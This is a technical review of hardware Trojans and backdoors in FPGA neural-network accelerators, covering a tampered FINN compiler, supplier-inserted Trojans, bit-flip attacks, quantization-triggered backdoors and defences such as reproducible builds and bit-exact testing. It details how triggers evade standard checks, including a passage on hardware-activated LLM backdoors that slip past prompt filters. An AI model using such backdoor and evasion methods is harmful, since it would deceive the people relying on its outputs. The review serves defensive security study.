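The periodic subtraction lowers accuracy by 0.90 percentage points on the CNN and 1.53 on the digit network, so an owner who allowed a two-point drop would accept it on either one.

### What FINN's own checks looked at

FINN can verify a network at five points during a build, according to *Builder*, the reference for its build settings. All five checks are off by default. To use them, a user must choose the points and supply a test input and its expected output, which FINN compares with the output it gets.

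The first three checks run the graph as a Python program, one after FINN imports the network, one after it tidies up the graph and one after it streamlines the graph. The fourth comes after folding. FINN's *Functional Verification* explains that for this check FINN generates C++ for each HLS layer, compiles it and runs it as ordinary software. FINN generates the C++ that will become hardware, which is the code that Ahmed and colleagues altered, only after these first four checks have finished.

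The fifth check simulates the Verilog of the whole accelerator, including the Trojan. If the user supplies one image, the Trojan's counter never gets past one. Older FINN documentation indicates that the simulated circuit is reset before each run, which returns the counter to zero. A user could therefore run this check on a thousand images, one at a time, without the counter reaching five.

Ahmed and colleagues write that FINN's verification supports only a single input. *Command Line Entry*, FINN's guide to running builds, merely recommends a single input, because simulating the Verilog can take a long time, especially for large networks. FINN also has a setting that sends several images through the simulated circuit, but uses it to measure speed. It lacks a check that keeps the circuit running from one image to the next and compares every output. Adding one looks like a modest change, although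 it would make the simulation slower.

### How much the attack proves

Ahmed and colleagues showed that someone who controls FINN can produce a tampered accelerator that works on a real board and passes FINN's own checks when the user follows the advice to test one image. Their evidence is weaker for the broader conclusion that widely used checks before and after compilation are insufficient. They set the trigger to the fifth image to make the experiment easy to reproduce, so a test of five images without a reset would have activated it. If the test compared logits, it would almost certainly have revealed the change. If it compared only the chosen class, it would have revealed the change only if the payload altered the network's answer for the fifth image. For the subtraction, that image would have to be one the network normally assigns to class 3.

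A standard accuracy test on the board would also have exposed most of the variants, since five of the six lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points on both networks. The sixth lowered the CNN's accuracy by 0.90 points, so at least 90 of the CNN's 10,000 predictions must have changed, and a bit-exact comparison with the quantized model would have detected this.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a later trigger or a smaller change to the logits. The owner would then need a longer test. With the 65,536-run counter that Pilato and colleagues used, the CNN would reach the trigger after about 33 seconds on the board at its normal speed. Simulating the same number of images in Verilog would take far too long. The experiment did not test a later trigger, since all six variants used the fifth image.

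They also did not test any outside detector. They compared the size, speed and power of the clean and altered circuits and judged the differences hard to notice (for example, LUT use in the CNN rose by at most 2.5%). They leave testing other checkers to future work. *Scalable Test Generation to Trigger Rare Targets in High-Level Synthesizable IPs* (Debnath, Chowdhury and Saha, 2024) describes one candidate, a tool that searches HLS source code for hidden functions that run only under rare conditions. It combines fuzzing, which keeps varying the test inputs and tracks which parts of the program they reach, with symbolic execution, which calculates the inputs needed to reach a particular part. Such a tool could examine the C++ that FINN generates. To find a counter, though, it would have to feed in long sequences of images without a reset, because no single image sets off the Trojan.

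The experiment also covers only the C++ version of the MVAU, which binary networks have to use. For wider numbers, FINN normally uses the RTL version if the layer has no built-in thresholds, so the last layer of a 4-bit network could well use a block that this Trojan doesn't affect. Someone who controls the compiler could alter the RTL block instead, but comparing it with the published copy would reveal the change.

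Gemmini, which generates accelerators with a shared grid of multipliers, has the same weakness as FINN. Ahmed and colleagues cite an attack on it by Bhuekar in which hidden instructions change individual bits of the network's parameters.

### Keeping the toolchain checkable

A builder who has clean copies of the tools can find both kinds of alteration by comparing files, often without knowing anything about the trigger. The builder first records the exact version of every tool in the chain, including FINN or hls4ml, their Python packages, the container they run in and the vendor's HLS compiler. The builder then computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compares it with the hash the developer published or the hash of another customer's copy. This works well against the attacker Pilato and colleagues had in mind, because an update altered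 for one customer has a different hash from everyone else's. It doesn't help if someone has tampered with the developer's public release, since every copy will then match.

Hashes of the tools also don't cover the options used to run them. In Pilato's experiment, the same altered compiler produced clean or tampered circuits depending on its command line. The builder should save the complete commands and settings files for every build and investigate any undocumented option.

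FINN already keeps some useful evidence. By default, it saves a copy of the network graph after each build step, along with a log and, in a full build, the final hardware settings. In the attack by Ahmed and colleagues, the altered compiler attaches the details of the trigger and payload to the last MVAU in the graph. These details should be visible in the copy FINN saves after choosing between the C++ and RTL versions of each layer, unless the attacker removes them first. The generated C++ is also worth keeping. A counter of processed images in an MVAU's code would be suspicious, because the normal calculation doesn't need one.

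Compiling twice makes such an addition much easier to spot. The builder obtains two copies of the same version of FINN separately and installs them on two machines, preferably run by different administrators. The builder then gives both the same network and settings. The second build needs the same folding as the first, which the builder can take from the first build's record of its final hardware settings. The two sets of C++ should be identical apart from details such as file paths and dates.

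An auditor has to check the HLS compiler separately. According to FINN's *Developer documentation*, users can rerun the HLS builds outside FINN's container. An auditor can therefore compile the saved C++ on another machine, using an independently obtained copy of the same HLS compiler, and compare the resulting RTL with the original. The compiler versions have to match, because a newer version may generate quite different RTL from the same C++.

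| Comparison | Can it reveal an altered FINN? | Can it reveal an altered HLS compiler? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tools with published hashes | Yes | Yes | A public release that is itself altered; hidden options |
| C++ from two FINN installations | Yes | No | An alteration in both copies |
| RTL from two HLS installations, using the same C++ | No | Yes | An alteration in both copies |
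| C++ with its RTL, using BLAST | No | Yes, for the three known additions | Delays and shortened loops in dataflow designs |
| Quantized model with the simulated accelerator, over many images without a reset | Yes, if the test reaches the trigger | Only if the outputs change | Late triggers, added delay and wasted energy |

If both installations might contain the same alteration, the builder can compile the network with two different tools, such as FINN and hls4ml. The C++ and the circuits will be very different, but if both conversions are bit-exact, the two circuits' logits should agree on every image, apart from any fixed scaling that one tool leaves out. This takes much more work, because the network has to suit both compilers.

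Comparing the C++ from two FINN installations is quick, because FINN has a predefined list of build steps that stops after code generation, before any synthesis. The builder can make this comparison for every new version of the network and run HLS, which takes hours, only on the versions that pass.

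## When a bought-in accelerator block has been altered

A builder can compile a network twice and compare the results only if they run the compiler themselves. When a company buys the accelerator as a finished block, called an IP (intellectual property) core, the supplier runs the tools and may deliver encrypted code or just a bitstream, so the customer doesn't see the intermediate files. A customer who has the trained network can still calculate what the block should output.

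A dishonest supplier's options depend partly on how much it knows about the network. Researchers have demonstrated attacks for a supplier that knows every weight and for one that sees only the inner layers. Other attacks work even if the network doesn't exist yet when the supplier makes the hardware.

### A supplier who knows the whole network

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, assumed that the supplier has the network's structure and all its weights but none of the training or test images. A company shares this information when it wants its weights wired into the circuit. The attacker chooses one image as the trigger and calculates which neurons (single output values of a layer) must change for the network to misclassify it. The Trojan monitors the values entering that layer. When they match those the trigger image produces, the Trojan changes the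 chosen neurons, and the error spreads through the later layers to the final answer.

In a seven-layer network for MNIST digits, the fifth layer has 5,880 neurons. Changing an average of 0.03% of them, or about two neurons, was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen image. Forcing one particular wrong answer took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. On the other test images, the altered networks always gave the same answers as the originals.

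These figures are for neurons whose outputs have no upper limit. In a similar test with random trigger images, limiting the outputs to between −1 and 1 raised the number of altered neurons from about 5 to about 89. Activations of a few bits also have a limited range, so the higher number is probably a better guide for a low-precision accelerator.

Clements and Lao ran all their experiments in software on graphics processors and didn't build the trigger circuit, so their results don't show how closely a camera image would have to match the trigger. This matters because a camera rarely takes exactly the same picture twice.

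A supplier has even more control if it also trains the network. In *Hu-Fu*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained some of a network's weights to confuse aeroplanes with cars, then trained the rest so that the complete network classified both correctly. When the trigger arrives, the altered accelerator leaves this second group of weights out of its sums. With the Trojan off, the network was 91.78% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.79% for a clean network. With the Trojan on, it misclassified 92.6% of aeroplanes and cars as each other. The trigger can be as simple as a signal on one of the chip's pins, so no set of test images would activate the Trojan. The weight file wouldn't look suspicious, because it gives correct answers on clean hardware.

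*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) also splits the attack between the weights and the hardware, but it can start from a network that someone else has trained. The attacker adjusts the network so that up to three neurons react unusually strongly to a mark, such as a small red square. On its own, the network still classifies marked images correctly. The accelerator monitors those neurons and, when they react strongly, changes the logits in favour of the attacker's class. The attack worked on every marked image in several datasets, including CIFAR-10. Software that scans models for hidden behaviour found nothing, because the model is harmless without the hardware.

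An owner who trained the network could detect this attack by comparing the delivered weights with the originals, if the delivered weights are readable. The comparison wouldn't help an owner who had downloaded a network that was already altered. The hardware evidence is more limited than the software evidence. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the group synthesized its circuits for a 45-nanometre process, which means custom chips. The group also didn't try any hardware tests for Trojans, because it considered them impractical for detecting such a small change.

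Later work extends the attack to language models. A fixed change to the output scores can't produce a coherent reply. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) therefore put the unwanted behaviour into the weights and used the hardware only to switch it on. When the aim was to make the model refuse a request, the attack succeeded in up to 99.5% of cases with a trigger in the prompt, and in up to 99.9% when the model produced the trigger while writing its reply. A filter that checks prompts would miss the second kind of trigger, because the prompt contains nothing unusual.

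*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that ran on an actual FPGA. The target was an accelerator for a convolutional network whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and it identifies the suits of playing cards with 85% accuracy. The Trojan makes a single neuron in the first layer fire constantly, after which the accelerator identifies every card as hearts.

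None of these attacks targets an object detector, which reports where objects are as well as what they are. A Trojan in a detector could make it miss an object or misplace its outline, and accuracy on single-object images wouldn't measure either effect.

### A supplier who sees only the inner layers

A company can withhold part of the network from its supplier. In the scenario that Odetola and Hasan studied, the supplier has only the middle layers and some validation data, but it can use this data to find out which values normally pass through each layer.

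One Trojan monitors a single position in a layer's output (its feature map). The attacker checks which values this position takes across the validation data and picks a range that rarely occurs. When a value falls in that range, the circuit shuffles the layer's weight channels, so it applies each filter's weights to the wrong input grids. In a small trial convolution, this changed 72% of the output values by more than 95%. The weights stay the same, so comparing them with the owner's copy would not reveal the Trojan.

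Odetola and Hasan built two small CNNs with HLS for the type of chip on the PYNQ-Z1, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They ran five batches of 200 images through each network, and the Trojan activated on between 5 and 9 images per batch. They call this trigger rate the attack's "effectiveness", but it doesn't measure harm, and they don't report accuracy with the Trojan active. Nine activations in 200 images could lower accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, and the loss might be smaller because the later layers may still produce the correct class for some of those images.

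The range of 5 to 9 comes from a Trojan in the first convolutional layer, which the owner is supposed to keep in-house. According to the paper, Trojans in the other layers behaved similarly.

It also calls the triggering completely random, which makes the attack sound harder to find than it is. Whether the Trojan activates depends only on the image, so an image that triggers it once will always trigger it. The error is therefore easier to reproduce than one caused by a counter, like the one Ahmed and colleagues used, where the result depends on how many images came before. At the lowest rate in these tests, 1,000 images would activate the Trojan about 25 times, and a bit-exact comparison of the block's outputs would almost certainly expose it.

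Odetola, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *FeSHI*, chose the rare values more systematically. The values in a layer's output roughly follow a bell curve, and the supplier can estimate its shape from little data. The limits of the normal range estimated from 100 images were within 4% of those estimated from 1,000. The trigger is a range of values more than three standard deviations from the average. The payload sets many of the layer's values to zero.

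The Trojan can monitor the whole layer, one channel or a single value. In the first convolutional layer of the MNIST network, this choice affected how often the Trojan activated.

| Part of the layer monitored | Number of values | Activations per 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3,456 | 10 to 20 |
| One channel | 576 | 4 to 15 |
| One value | 1 | 0 to 5 |

If the 3,456 values followed a perfect bell curve, several would lie beyond three standard deviations in almost every image. The Trojan activated on at most a tenth of the images, so the chosen range must cover only a small part of the tail.

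Unlike the earlier study, this one measured lost accuracy. In the second convolutional layer, setting 38% of the values to zero reduced accuracy by 10%, and setting 88% to zero reduced it by 90%. These figures appear to be for a payload that acts on every image. If it acts on 20 images in 200, a 90% loss on those images becomes about 9% over the whole test. With the single-value trigger, the overall loss would be about 2% at most, which an owner could mistake for the effect of quantization.

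Odetola and colleagues suggest testing the block with unusual inputs that push its values to extremes. They also describe a version of the Trojan designed to resist this test. It stores five ranges and uses a value from the image to select one, so an extreme input may fall in a range that isn't in use. To counter this version, they suggest giving the supplier validation data unrelated to the images the accelerator will process, so that the attacker chooses ranges that might never occur in real use. They didn't test this defence. It could also make the Trojan activate more often, because a value that is rare in the unrelated data may be common in real data. In that case, the Trojan would activate so often that the owner would soon notice.

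### A supplier who doesn't know the network

The supplier of an overlay engine may have no network to study, but it can still make the engine calculate incorrectly. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections*, did this to an accelerator of their own design, which handles filters of three sizes. Multiplexers connect its processing elements differently for each size. For a three-by-three filter, three elements form a group, and each handles one row.

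The Trojan inverts the control signal of one multiplexer. Depending on the multiplexer, a group either adds a neighbouring group's result to its own or loses the products from one or two rows of its filter. The weights and individual multiplications are still correct, but the sums are wrong.

Hou and colleagues tested two triggers. The first is the setting for a particular filter size, so the Trojan acts whenever the accelerator uses filters of that size. The second is a 20-bit pattern in the image data. LeNet classified MNIST digits, and the other two networks classified CIFAR-10 images.

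| Network | Accuracy without the Trojan | Accuracy with the 20-bit trigger | Accuracy with the filter-size trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.21% | 86.20% | 8.93% |
| AlexNet | 86.82% | 72.73% | 10.00% |
| VGG | 90.26% | 78.75% | 10.00% |

The Trojan reduced accuracy by about 11.5 to 89.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes 8.93% and 86.20% as the smallest and largest drops, but these are the accuracies that remained with the Trojan active.

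The filter-size trigger reduces the accuracy of all three networks to chance level for ten classes, so even a brief test would expose it. The image trigger is harder to find, especially when its pattern is long. An 8-bit pattern activated the Trojan on 99.98% of CIFAR-10 images. Random data would match eight bits at one fixed position in only about one of every 256 images, so the circuit evidently checks many positions in each image. A 16-bit pattern activated the Trojan on 37.53% of the images, and a 20-bit pattern on 5.42%. A 24-bit pattern activated it on almost none, so a test on the standard images would probably miss it.

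Only 0.45% of the ordinary MNIST images contained the 20-bit pattern, too few to explain LeNet's loss of 12 percentage points of accuracy. The loss must come mainly from images that Hou and colleagues edited to include the pattern, with changes that are nearly invisible to a person. The accuracies with the 20-bit trigger therefore apply when an attacker controls many of the images, not in normal use.

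Hou and colleagues also propose a circuit for finding this kind of Trojan. It sends a signal along two paths through 64 switches, and a component at the end, called an arbiter, records which copy arrives first. The paths have the same design, but small manufacturing differences, unique to each chip, make one slightly faster. The accelerator's configuration bits set the switches, so if a Trojan inverts one of the bits, the signals take different routes and sometimes a different copy arrives first. The owner looks for such changes by comparing the results with a record made when the design was clean.

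The owner locates the Trojan by repeating the races while bypassing the switches four at a time. In one experiment by Hou and colleagues, the Trojan affected the first group. All the results matched the clean record when they bypassed that group, but only 91% to 98% matched when they bypassed any other.

This is good evidence that the circuit can locate an active Trojan, but a buyer would have trouble using it. The circuit detects an inverted configuration bit, so the Trojan has to be active during the measurement, and the owner may not know how to activate it. The clean record has to come from the same chip, because every chip has different delays. A customer whose block was altered before delivery has no such record and would also have to trust the same supplier to build the detector. Hou and colleagues report no measurements at different temperatures or voltages, which also affect delays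 and could cause false alarms.

### A Trojan that gets its target later

Scrambling an overlay's connections harms every network that uses them. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) aimed instead to change how one network handles one kind of image. They altered AMD's overlay engine, the DPU, so that an attacker could specify the target network after the DPU was already in use.

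The DPU has a load engine that copies weights from external memory into an on-chip buffer. Warnecke and colleagues added a small memory for replacement weights and a list of the addresses of the weights to be replaced. When the load engine fetches data from an address on the list, the altered circuit writes the replacements into the buffer. The rest of the DPU then calculates correctly with the wrong weights, and the calculation takes no extra clock cycles. The supplier can leave the list empty, which keeps the Trojan inactive. Later, someone who has obtained the network from a device in use can work out a few replacement weights and load them.

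Warnecke and colleagues tried this on a ZCU104 FPGA board with VGG-16 trained to recognize German traffic signs. They needed no training data, only 30 photographs of stop signs they had taken themselves. The trigger was a pattern covering 6.25% of the image. With 30 replaced weights, the accelerator classified 78.15% of the stop signs bearing this pattern as right-of-way signs. On ordinary images it was about 94% accurate, almost the same as the clean quantized network. Before quantization to 8 bits, seven replacements had been enough for a 90% success rate.

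The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage fits the roughly 44,000 weights in the last layer, the only one the attack changes. VGG-16 has many millions of weights, so the altered share of the whole network is far smaller.

The load engine replaces the weights inside the accelerator, after they leave external memory. The owner can't detect this by hashing the model file or reading the weights back from external memory, because both copies are still correct.

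Warnecke and colleagues suggest running many images through both the accelerator and the quantized model in software. If none of the images contain the pattern, comparing only the chosen classes may show no difference. Comparing logits should work better, because the replaced weights are in the last layer and feed mostly into the right-of-way logit, so they probably change it slightly on many ordinary images too. The owner could also rearrange the weights before sending them to the accelerator, which would keep the Trojan from finding its targets but wouldn't reveal it.

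The attacker needs access twice, first to the supply chain and then to a device in use. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could manage both. They point out that different people can carry out the two parts without knowing the details of each other's work. The second part could happen during a car's routine inspection, through a remote connection or inside the company that deploys the network. An attacker could also put the Trojan in every car of a given model and load the replacement weights into only a few.

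On an FPGA, however, the first access may be unnecessary. Warnecke and colleagues loaded their replacement weights by installing a new bitstream, and anyone who can do that can install a different circuit without help from the supplier. They describe a separate channel for loading the weights but didn't build one. The two-part design makes more sense for a custom chip, whose circuit nobody can change after manufacture, or for an FPGA that accepts only authenticated bitstreams. Their experiment shows that the replacement works on real hardware, but not that an attacker could load the weights into a device protected in this way.

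Splitting the attack also defeats acceptance testing. While the list is empty, the accelerator gives the right output for every image, so even a perfect test of its outputs at delivery would not reveal the attack. To detect the attack from the accelerator's outputs, the owner would have to repeat the comparison on devices in use.

An altered block can also start producing errors after delivery without the attacker accessing it again. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes altered MAC units that wear out early, so they pass the final tests and produce errors later. In that attack, a foundry or block supplier changes a custom chip before manufacture, but a supplier who delivers only a bitstream for a standard FPGA can't alter the silicon.

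The attacks leave different signs for an owner who checks weights or runs ordinary test images.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Would comparing the weights reveal it? | Would ordinary test images activate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Control of both training and hardware | No, because the owner has no clean original | No |
| Amgain and colleagues | The whole network, with permission to change weights | Yes, if the owner has a clean original and can read the delivered weights | No |
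| Clements and Lao | The whole network | No | No |
| Odetola and Hasan | The inner layers and validation data | No | Yes, on 5 to 9 images in 200 |
| Odetola and colleagues | The inner layers and validation data | No | Usually, on up to 20 images in 200 |
| Hou and colleagues | The accelerator's design | No | Yes with the filter-size trigger; rarely with a long image pattern |
| Warnecke and colleagues | The accelerator's design, then the network and access to the device | No | Not before loading; afterwards, the logits would probably differ |

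### Hidden layers, encrypted blocks and contracts

Keeping the first and last layers in-house prevents some attacks. A supplier who doesn't know the classes can't aim to turn a stop sign into a right-of-way sign. Clements and Lao's method also fails, because the attacker needs all the later layers to calculate which neurons to change. But a supplier can still lower the network's accuracy, as the two attacks on inner layers did. Hiding layers also doesn't stop a Trojan like the one by Hou and colleagues, which needs no knowledge of the network.

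Because the owner controls the layers on both sides of the block, they can also record all its inputs and outputs and compare the outputs with those of the quantized model. This comparison can reveal errors that later layers would have hidden. The owner should withhold some of the validation data from the supplier for this test, because a supplier who had all of it could choose a trigger that none of the test images activate.

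Clements and Lao considered two other ways to hide a design from its manufacturer, disguising the circuit and dividing the manufacturing between factories. They expected both to hide very little, because a neural network repeats the same few operations throughout. They had more hope for training the network to withstand small disturbances, though they hadn't tested it. They reasoned that an attacker would then have to alter more neurons, which might make the extra hardware large enough to detect.

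AMD publishes the DPU's Verilog in encrypted form under the IEEE 1735 standard. The encryption is meant to prevent copying, but it also stops customers from checking the code for a Trojan. It doesn't reliably prevent tampering either. Warnecke and colleagues cite successful attacks on the standard and conclude that someone could decrypt a block, change it and encrypt it again. Customers can detect a change made in transit by comparing hashes with the supplier, but this won't reveal a change that the supplier made.

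None of these studies examines contracts. Warnecke and colleagues come closest, outlining two strategies for protecting a design. In the first, the company restricts access to the design files, vets everyone who works on them, verifies the tools and requires the same of every block supplier. In the second, it publishes all the source files so that outsiders can check them. Either strategy can fail if someone replaces the approved design before manufacture. For an FPGA, the equivalent would be replacing the bitstream before delivery.

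A contract can give the customer the means to look for a Trojan. The most useful term would probably require the supplier to deliver the source code, settings and exact tool versions, so that the customer can build the bitstream themselves. They would still have to examine the source, because a bitstream built from altered code would contain the same Trojan. If the supplier refuses to hand over the source, the contract can at least require bit-exact outputs and state the exact number of clock cycles per image. It can also allow the customer to repeat the tests on devices in use, because a Trojan like the one in the DPU would not affect the results until then. Even with these terms, the customer has to do the checking, and Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*, treat verification by end users as a challenge even for operators of critical infrastructure.

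## How few bits change what an altered weight can do

Several attacks on bought-in blocks depend on changing a few weights. A low-precision weight can take only a few values, so an attacker can do less harm by changing any one of them. But the scales, biases and thresholds usually keep more bits, and changing one can ruin a whole layer. Rounding also gives an attacker another way to hide a backdoor.

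### One flipped bit

Chips usually store signed integers in two's complement. In an 8-bit number, the top bit counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping the top bit of the weight 25 from 0 to 1 gives 25 − 128 = −103. In a 4-bit weight, the top bit counts as −8, so the same flip turns 3 into −5. Flipping the only bit of a binary weight turns 1 into −1 or the reverse. In the second convolution of the CIFAR-10 network, which adds 576 products for each output, this changes the total by 2.

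The binary flip is at least as large as the 8-bit one relative to the highest total the layer could produce, but most trained 8-bit weights are far below their maximum. If a typical weight has a magnitude of 10, a change of 128 is larger than a dozen such weights combined. In a binary layer all the weights have the same magnitude, so a flipped one can't dominate the sum.

Floating-point weights are much more vulnerable to bit flips. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit 0.1 turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁷. Gongye and Fei's *One Flip Away from Chaos* cites earlier work in which one such flip could severely damage a network for nearly half of the weights tried.

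Integers also did better in tests with physical faults. In neutron-beam experiments on FPGAs, *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (2024) found that an 8-bit integer design could complete over six times as many fault-free runs as a 32-bit floating-point one. That figure counts completed runs, so a faster circuit also raises it. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to disturb a memory chip holding the parameters of four image classifiers. The integer versions lost less accuracy than the floating-point ones, with the best trade-off at 8 bits rather than 4.

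Using fewer bits may not help further, partly because of how memory stores the weights. If each 4-bit weight has a byte to itself, half of all random flips land in unused padding. *SPINE* (2026), which simulated accumulating faults on microcontrollers, found that packing the weights tightly removes this protection. On an FPGA, the amount of padding depends on the folding. When the second convolution's binary weights take up 16 memory blocks, as in the earlier example, only one bit in eight holds a weight.

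Protecting only the top bits isn't safe. *SPINE* attributes most silent errors to low-order bits. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, cite work in which changing a higher bit often did less damage than changing a lower one, because later layers masked the larger change.

### Attacks that choose their bits

An attacker who knows the weights can do far more damage than random faults. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) describe their earlier attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18, in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, the level of guessing. The attack uses the weights and some test images to estimate which flip would increase the error most, makes that flip and repeats the search.

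Their newer attack controls which wrong answer the network gives. About 27 flips made ResNet-18 classify every test image of a hen as a goose, but its overall accuracy also fell from 69.2% to about 59.5%, which an ordinary test would reveal. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) largely avoids this drop. An average of 7.37 flips made an 8-bit ResNet-18 misclassify one chosen image, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.09 percentage points. With a trigger pattern added to the images, 3.4 flips were enough for a 95.6% success rate.

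Binary weights make these attacks harder. Rakin and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-20, a small network with about 270,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's goal | Average flips, 8-bit weights | Average flips, binary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Put every image in one class | 5.2 | 35.5 |
| Turn one class into another | 4.4 | 17 |
| Turn one class into another and limit the damage to the rest | 3.6 | 16 |

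The protection lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and 16 flips still change only a tiny share of the network. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites a more favourable comparison, in which binary weights raised the number of flips needed from 28 to 541. That attack only tried to increase the network's error. Forcing every image into one class took just 35.5 flips and also reduces a ten-class network's accuracy to that of guessing, so 541 probably overstates the protection.

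The number of bit flips matters most to an attacker who has to disturb a memory chip physically, because each flip takes effort and may fail. An attacker who can edit the weight file can change a thousand weights as easily as one.

### The wide numbers that owners forget

Abumandour and colleagues showed in November 2026 that an attacker may not need to choose individual bits. Integer networks usually keep their biases, the constants added to each sum, at 32 bits. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, flipping one random bit in the biases lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a random flip in the quantized weights was zero.

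The size of a bias explains the difference. With 8-bit inputs and weights, the second convolution's total can't exceed about 18.8 million. Flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit bias changes it by about 1.07 billion, 57 times that limit. Flipping any of the top seven bits would push the total past its normal limit, so the channel would give nearly the same output at every position of every image.

Abumandour and colleagues made random bit flips in the numbers stored with many bits in six CNNs, without using the weights or any test images. Within 32 flips, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing or lower in at least 89.8% of runs on each network. The attack still succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on two ResNets whose weights were reduced to 6 or 4 bits, because the biases stayed at 32 bits.

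Narrower weights make a random bit flip more likely to hit a wide parameter, such as a bias. The CIFAR-10 network has 1,930 output channels. If each had a 32-bit bias, the biases would make up about 0.5% of the parameter bits with 8-bit weights and nearly 4% with binary weights.

FINN reduces this risk by merging biases and scales into thresholds, which need to be only as wide as the accumulator. But flipping one bit of a threshold can still disable a channel. In the binary second convolution, totals range from −576 to 576 and fit in 11 bits. Flipping the top bit of a threshold of 20 changes it to −1,004, which is below every possible total, so the channel always outputs 1. Flipping one weight in the same filter would change each total by only 2.

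A scale can affect even more outputs, because a whole layer may share it. In an example from Gongye and Fei, the circuit divides each total by an 8-bit scale of 134. Flipping the scale's top bit turns it into 6. A total of 6,700 should give 50, but now gives 1,117, which the circuit clips to 127. Most of the layer's outputs end up at the upper or lower limit. For more than half of the layers in an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, flipping the top bit of the layer's scale reduced the network's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

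These scales can be hard to find. Gongye and Fei flipped every one of the roughly 47,000 bits in a small compiled network and ran each altered version on a real DPU. About a fifth of the flips (about a quarter, according to the paper's abstract) crashed the program, froze the board or severely reduced accuracy. In the part of the file labelled as weights and biases, only 0.33% of the flips were that serious, mostly in the top two bits of the output biases. The scales were in the DPU's instructions, so an owner who checked only the weights and biases would have missed them.

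Activation tables and accumulator widths need protection too. If a network uses a table for its sigmoid function, altering one entry changes the function's output for every input in that entry's interval. An attacker could choose an interval that ordinary images rarely reach, so the entry would work as a trigger. A narrowed accumulator can work the same way, since only some images make it overflow.

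Many defences protect the weights but not these other numbers. Abumandour and colleagues tested a defence that clips unusually large activations, and it didn't lower their attack's success rate on any of the six CNNs. An 8-bit layer already clips its outputs, so a damaged channel's outputs can stay at the limit without looking abnormal. They also tested a network that has extra classifiers attached to its inner layers and picks one at random for each image. The median number of bit flips needed rose only from 4 to 6, because a fault near the input reaches almost all of the classifiers.

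Ma and Bloom's October 2026 method repairs weights while the network runs. They train each row of weights to follow a smooth pattern, then replace any value that departs sharply from it with an estimate based on the rest of the row. On six regression tasks, this repair combined with fault-aware training let the network run a median of 2.04 times as long before its error rose by 5%, compared with 1.62 times for a standard error-correcting code. They assumed the scales were protected and didn't test faults in them. The method is designed for random damage, so an attacker might choose altered weights that fit the pattern.

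*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) uses mathematical proof instead of testing sample faults. But it assumes the network converts its stored integers back to real numbers and calculates in floating point, so its proofs don't directly cover a circuit that calculates with integers.

### A large change can give itself away

Quantization can also hinder an attacker. When Warnecke and colleagues prepared the replacement weights for their DPU Trojan, they wanted to change as few weights as possible, but a few large changes before quantization altered almost every stored integer in the layer.

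Altering one weight can change the integers for the others in its layer because they share a scale that depends on the largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.5 and an attacker raises another to 2.0, an 8-bit quantizer's steps become four times as large and the integers for the untouched weights shrink.

| Original weight | Integer when the largest weight is 0.5 | Integer when the largest weight is 2.0 |
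|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Warnecke and colleagues used the standard quantizer from AMD's Vitis AI and counted how many stored values changed. In VGG-16, one version of the backdoor altered only 13 weights, without limiting the size of each change. After quantization, 43,739 stored values differed, nearly the entire last layer. Another version made small changes to 80 weights, and exactly 80 stored values differed. In a face-recognition network with a much larger last layer, four large alterations changed more than 10.6 million stored values, while five smaller ones changed only five.

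A hardware Trojan with room for a few dozen replacement weights can't store 43,739 of them, so its designer has to use small changes. An owner with a clean record can easily notice a large change because the scale is different. If each filter has its own scale, the change disturbs only one filter.

With fewer bits, rounding also erases more small edits. If the largest weight is 0.5, an 8-bit step is about 0.004, so adding 0.01 to a weight changes its integer. A 4-bit step is about 0.07, and rounding would erase the same edit in roughly six cases out of seven. An attacker who edits the integers after quantization avoids both obstacles but can't exceed the available range.

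### Backdoors that appear after quantization

An attacker who trains the network can plan for the rounding so that a backdoor trigger works only after the network is quantized. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) calls this a quantization-conditioned backdoor.

The attack works because training can place weights just above or below the point where rounding changes direction. With steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.149 rounds to 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 rounds to 0.2. Ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel out. In a sum of 576 weights with every input equal to 1, they would typically add up to about 0.7. If the attacker makes rounding shift every weight by 0.049 in the same direction, the errors add up to about 28.

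A clean test of a full-precision network does not show that its deployed low-precision version is free of backdoors. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a network trained with a backdoor had about the same full-precision accuracy as a comparison network, around 83%. At 8 bits, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of images with the trigger.

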